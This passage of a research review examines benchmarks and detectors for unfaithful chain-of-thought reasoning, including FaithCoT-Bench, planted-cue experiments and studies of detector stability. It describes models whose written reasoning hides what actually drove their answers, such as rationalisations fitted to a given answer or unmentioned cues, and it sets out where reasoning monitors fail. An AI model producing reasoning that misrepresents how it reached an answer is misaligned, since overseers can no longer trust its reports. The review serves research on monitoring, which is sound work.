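*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on logic, maths, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain separately, discussed the doubtful cases, checked each other's labels and discarded any chain they still disagreed about. They judged over 300 chains unfaithful. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The circuit-based detector CIE-Scorer learned from labels of this kind.

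Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe a model's internal reasoning, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipped steps (24% of unfaithful cases) and selective explanations (20%). As with Jia and Mu's annotators, high agreement doesn't show that the criteria identify the mechanism. C and D can both give the same correct chain with their answer, so a reader, or a detector that agrees perfectly with the reader, has to give them the same label, which will be wrong for one of them.

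Checking the logic of the chain doesn't solve this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) distinguishes whether an answer is correct from whether the chain validly derives it. D's chain passes both checks, although D didn't use it.

Of the eleven detectors in the benchmark, language models acting as judges usually agreed best with the experts. On chains by Llama 3.1 8B, a judge that assessed the whole chain had F1 scores of 68 to 79, compared with 48 to 67 for adding mistakes and 35 to 44 for guessing. This is partly because the judge reads the same text as the experts. But on biology questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge scored only 42.5, compared with 66.7 for removing steps.

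### Right answers and wrong answers

In July 2026, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi reanalysed 1,303 of these labelled chains in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. The experts had marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. A detector can therefore score well just by recognising wrong answers. To control for this, Angdembay and colleagues scored each detector separately on the two groups. The table shows AUROCs for the 633 chains on which they could compare all the methods.

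| Signal of unfaithfulness | All chains | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong, according to the answer key | 0.70 | – | – |
| Removing steps changes the answer's probability little | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| The chain has many steps | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Many steps don't follow from earlier ones | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, as judge, finds the chain unfaithful | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

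On wrong answers, only the judge was reliably better than chance, and it did much worse there than on right answers. There may still be effects too small for this sample to detect. The experts may also have known which answers were wrong when they chose their labels, in which case the annotation would have created some of the link between correctness and faithfulness.

The step-removal test did worse than chance. For a chain with T steps and answer a, its score is

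score = (1/T) Σᵢ | P(a | full chain) − P(a | chain without step i) |

A high score should mean the answer depends on the chain. But among chains with right answers, those labelled unfaithful averaged 0.41 and those labelled faithful only 0.23. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a rationalisation written to fit a fixed answer is easier to disrupt. If so, the test scores surface robustness as unfaithfulness.

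This explanation is plausible, but the labels can't confirm it. The test measures how much the answer depends on the text, while the experts judged how the text looked. A chain can look like a rationalisation and still determine the answer, and the experts would then be wrong about the mechanism even though the test measured the dependence correctly.

The labels have also changed between versions. In the benchmark paper, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the release that Angdembay and colleagues used. Until late July 2026, the documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

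### Planted cues

A planted cue provides a label that doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. Angdembay and colleagues took maths problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a remark suggesting the right answer, and kept the chains that switched to that answer without mentioning the remark. This gave them 185 chains from Llama 3.1 8B. But when they gave Llama the same problems again without the remark, it solved 59% of them, so many of the switches could have happened by chance.

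The step-removal test was worse than chance on these labels too, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B. This adds less support than it seems to, because the comparison chains came from problems the model had solved without help, and the model is more likely to recover from a missing step when the problem is easier. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

They also told models the answer and asked them to justify it. Probes could distinguish these justifications from real solutions in all seven models tested, but a probe trained on them did no better than chance on the experts' labels. For Llama, a probe trained on the hinted chains did transfer to the experts' labels for wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62 across layers. A detector can therefore do very well on artificial cases without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

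In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a set of nine tasks that reduced the problem of chance switches. They sampled Qwen3-32B 50 times with a cue and 50 times without it. This shows reliably whether the cue affects the model's answers to a question, but leaves some doubt about whether it changed the answer in a particular chain. If the model chooses an option in 50% of runs without the cue and 80% with it, up to five-eighths of the cued runs that chose the option might have done so anyway. The researchers adjust their scores to allow for such cases.

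In one task, the cue is a Stanford professor's opinion. In earlier versions, the cue could point to a wrong answer, and language models could detect its influence with an AUROC above 0.96, mainly by checking whether the answer was correct, so the cue now always points to the right answer. The table compares three methods using the same product of two rates as Guan and colleagues, so guessing scores 0.25.

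| Method | Familiar kinds of question | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reading the chain, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 did best on familiar questions, while the probe did best on new ones. In another task, the user states a preference about a moral dilemma. Linear probes and GPT-5.2 scored about 0.8 on similar dilemmas but fell to chance on questions about whether a comment was sarcastic. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm questions. Models may be easier to sway when they are uncertain, so a detector could score well by detecting uncertainty rather than the influence of the user's preference.

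Other tasks involve predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will finish its reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues labelled each case by sampling 50 continuations from the same point, and kept only cases where at least 45 agreed. Probes trained on other subjects had AUROCs above 0.90, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-5.2 always predicted that the model was about to stop, although this was true in only half the cases. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain information a reader misses, but the labels concern what the model will do, so they don't show how it reached its answer.

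No method was best on every task. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference paper on the same tasks, reports that human reviewers often did no better than chance, and that a combination of all the methods outperformed the reviewers on six of seven tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about labels based on reading. But the researchers looked for tasks where reading falls short, so the failure rate doesn't apply to chains of thought in general.

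### When a detector changes its verdict

Even with good labels, a detector's results may be inconsistent. Mohammad and colleagues, who proved that some mechanisms must get the same score, also tested six detectors on 14,996 chains built from 750 questions. They altered the chains in ways that shouldn't affect their faithfulness, such as rewording them or translating between English and Turkish. They also trained each detector four times, changing only the random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training data.

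The first four columns of figures are AUROCs. The last two show how often a verdict changed after a supposedly harmless alteration and how often it changed on an unaltered chain when only the seed differed.

| What the detector uses | Familiar chains | New subject | New model | New language | Changed after alteration (%) | Changed with seed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31.0 | 9.3 |
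| Responses to edits | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Hidden states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 25.0 | 7.5 |
| Behaviour and internal features | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 27.0 | 8.1 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| SIFT, their own detector | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10.2 | 2.8 |

All five existing detectors lost at least 0.15 AUROC when transferred to a new language, but three of them lost only 0.05 to 0.09 on a new subject. Mohammad and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they report a loss of at least 0.15 for all five under transfer in general. Some of the changed verdicts may also have been correct. The researchers mainly checked that each alteration preserved the label, and they acknowledge that an alteration could still have changed the model's mechanism.

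They also conclude that random seeds cause more than 80% of the instability, but their figures support this only for the attention-based detector, where the share is 23.2 / 28.2, or 82%. The share is 27% for SIFT and 30% for each of the other four. Getting exactly 30% four times would be surprising if these were separate measurements.

SIFT uses the way hidden states change over the course of the chain, and it can abstain from giving a verdict. On a score that combines stability with sensitivity to real changes in faithfulness, it got 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best existing detector. Averaging four trained copies of that detector raised its score to 0.71, but four copies of SIFT scored 0.76. When Mohammad and colleagues had both methods give verdicts on 70% of chains, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance.

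However, these scores contain an error. The formula multiplies the result by the share of chains the detector judges, which was 49% for SIFT, so SIFT's score can't be higher than 0.49. The comparison is hard to interpret until someone recalculates the scores.

Seed noise matters most to someone who wants a verdict on a single chain. The attention detector changed its verdict on 23.2% of chains, on average, when only the seed changed. If all chains were equally unstable, about 13% of trained copies would give the less common verdict on any given chain. But the average would be the same if 46% of chains were equally likely to get either verdict and the verdict on the rest never changed. A tester can't tell from one verdict how stable it is. The detector's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the instability either, because its AUROC varied little across seeds (standard deviation 0.025).

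Mohammad and colleagues recommend combining three or four trained copies. This helps, but four copies will still agree by chance on one in eight of the coin-toss chains. More copies would make chance agreement rarer but wouldn't correct mistakes in the labels, because every copy is trained on the same labels.
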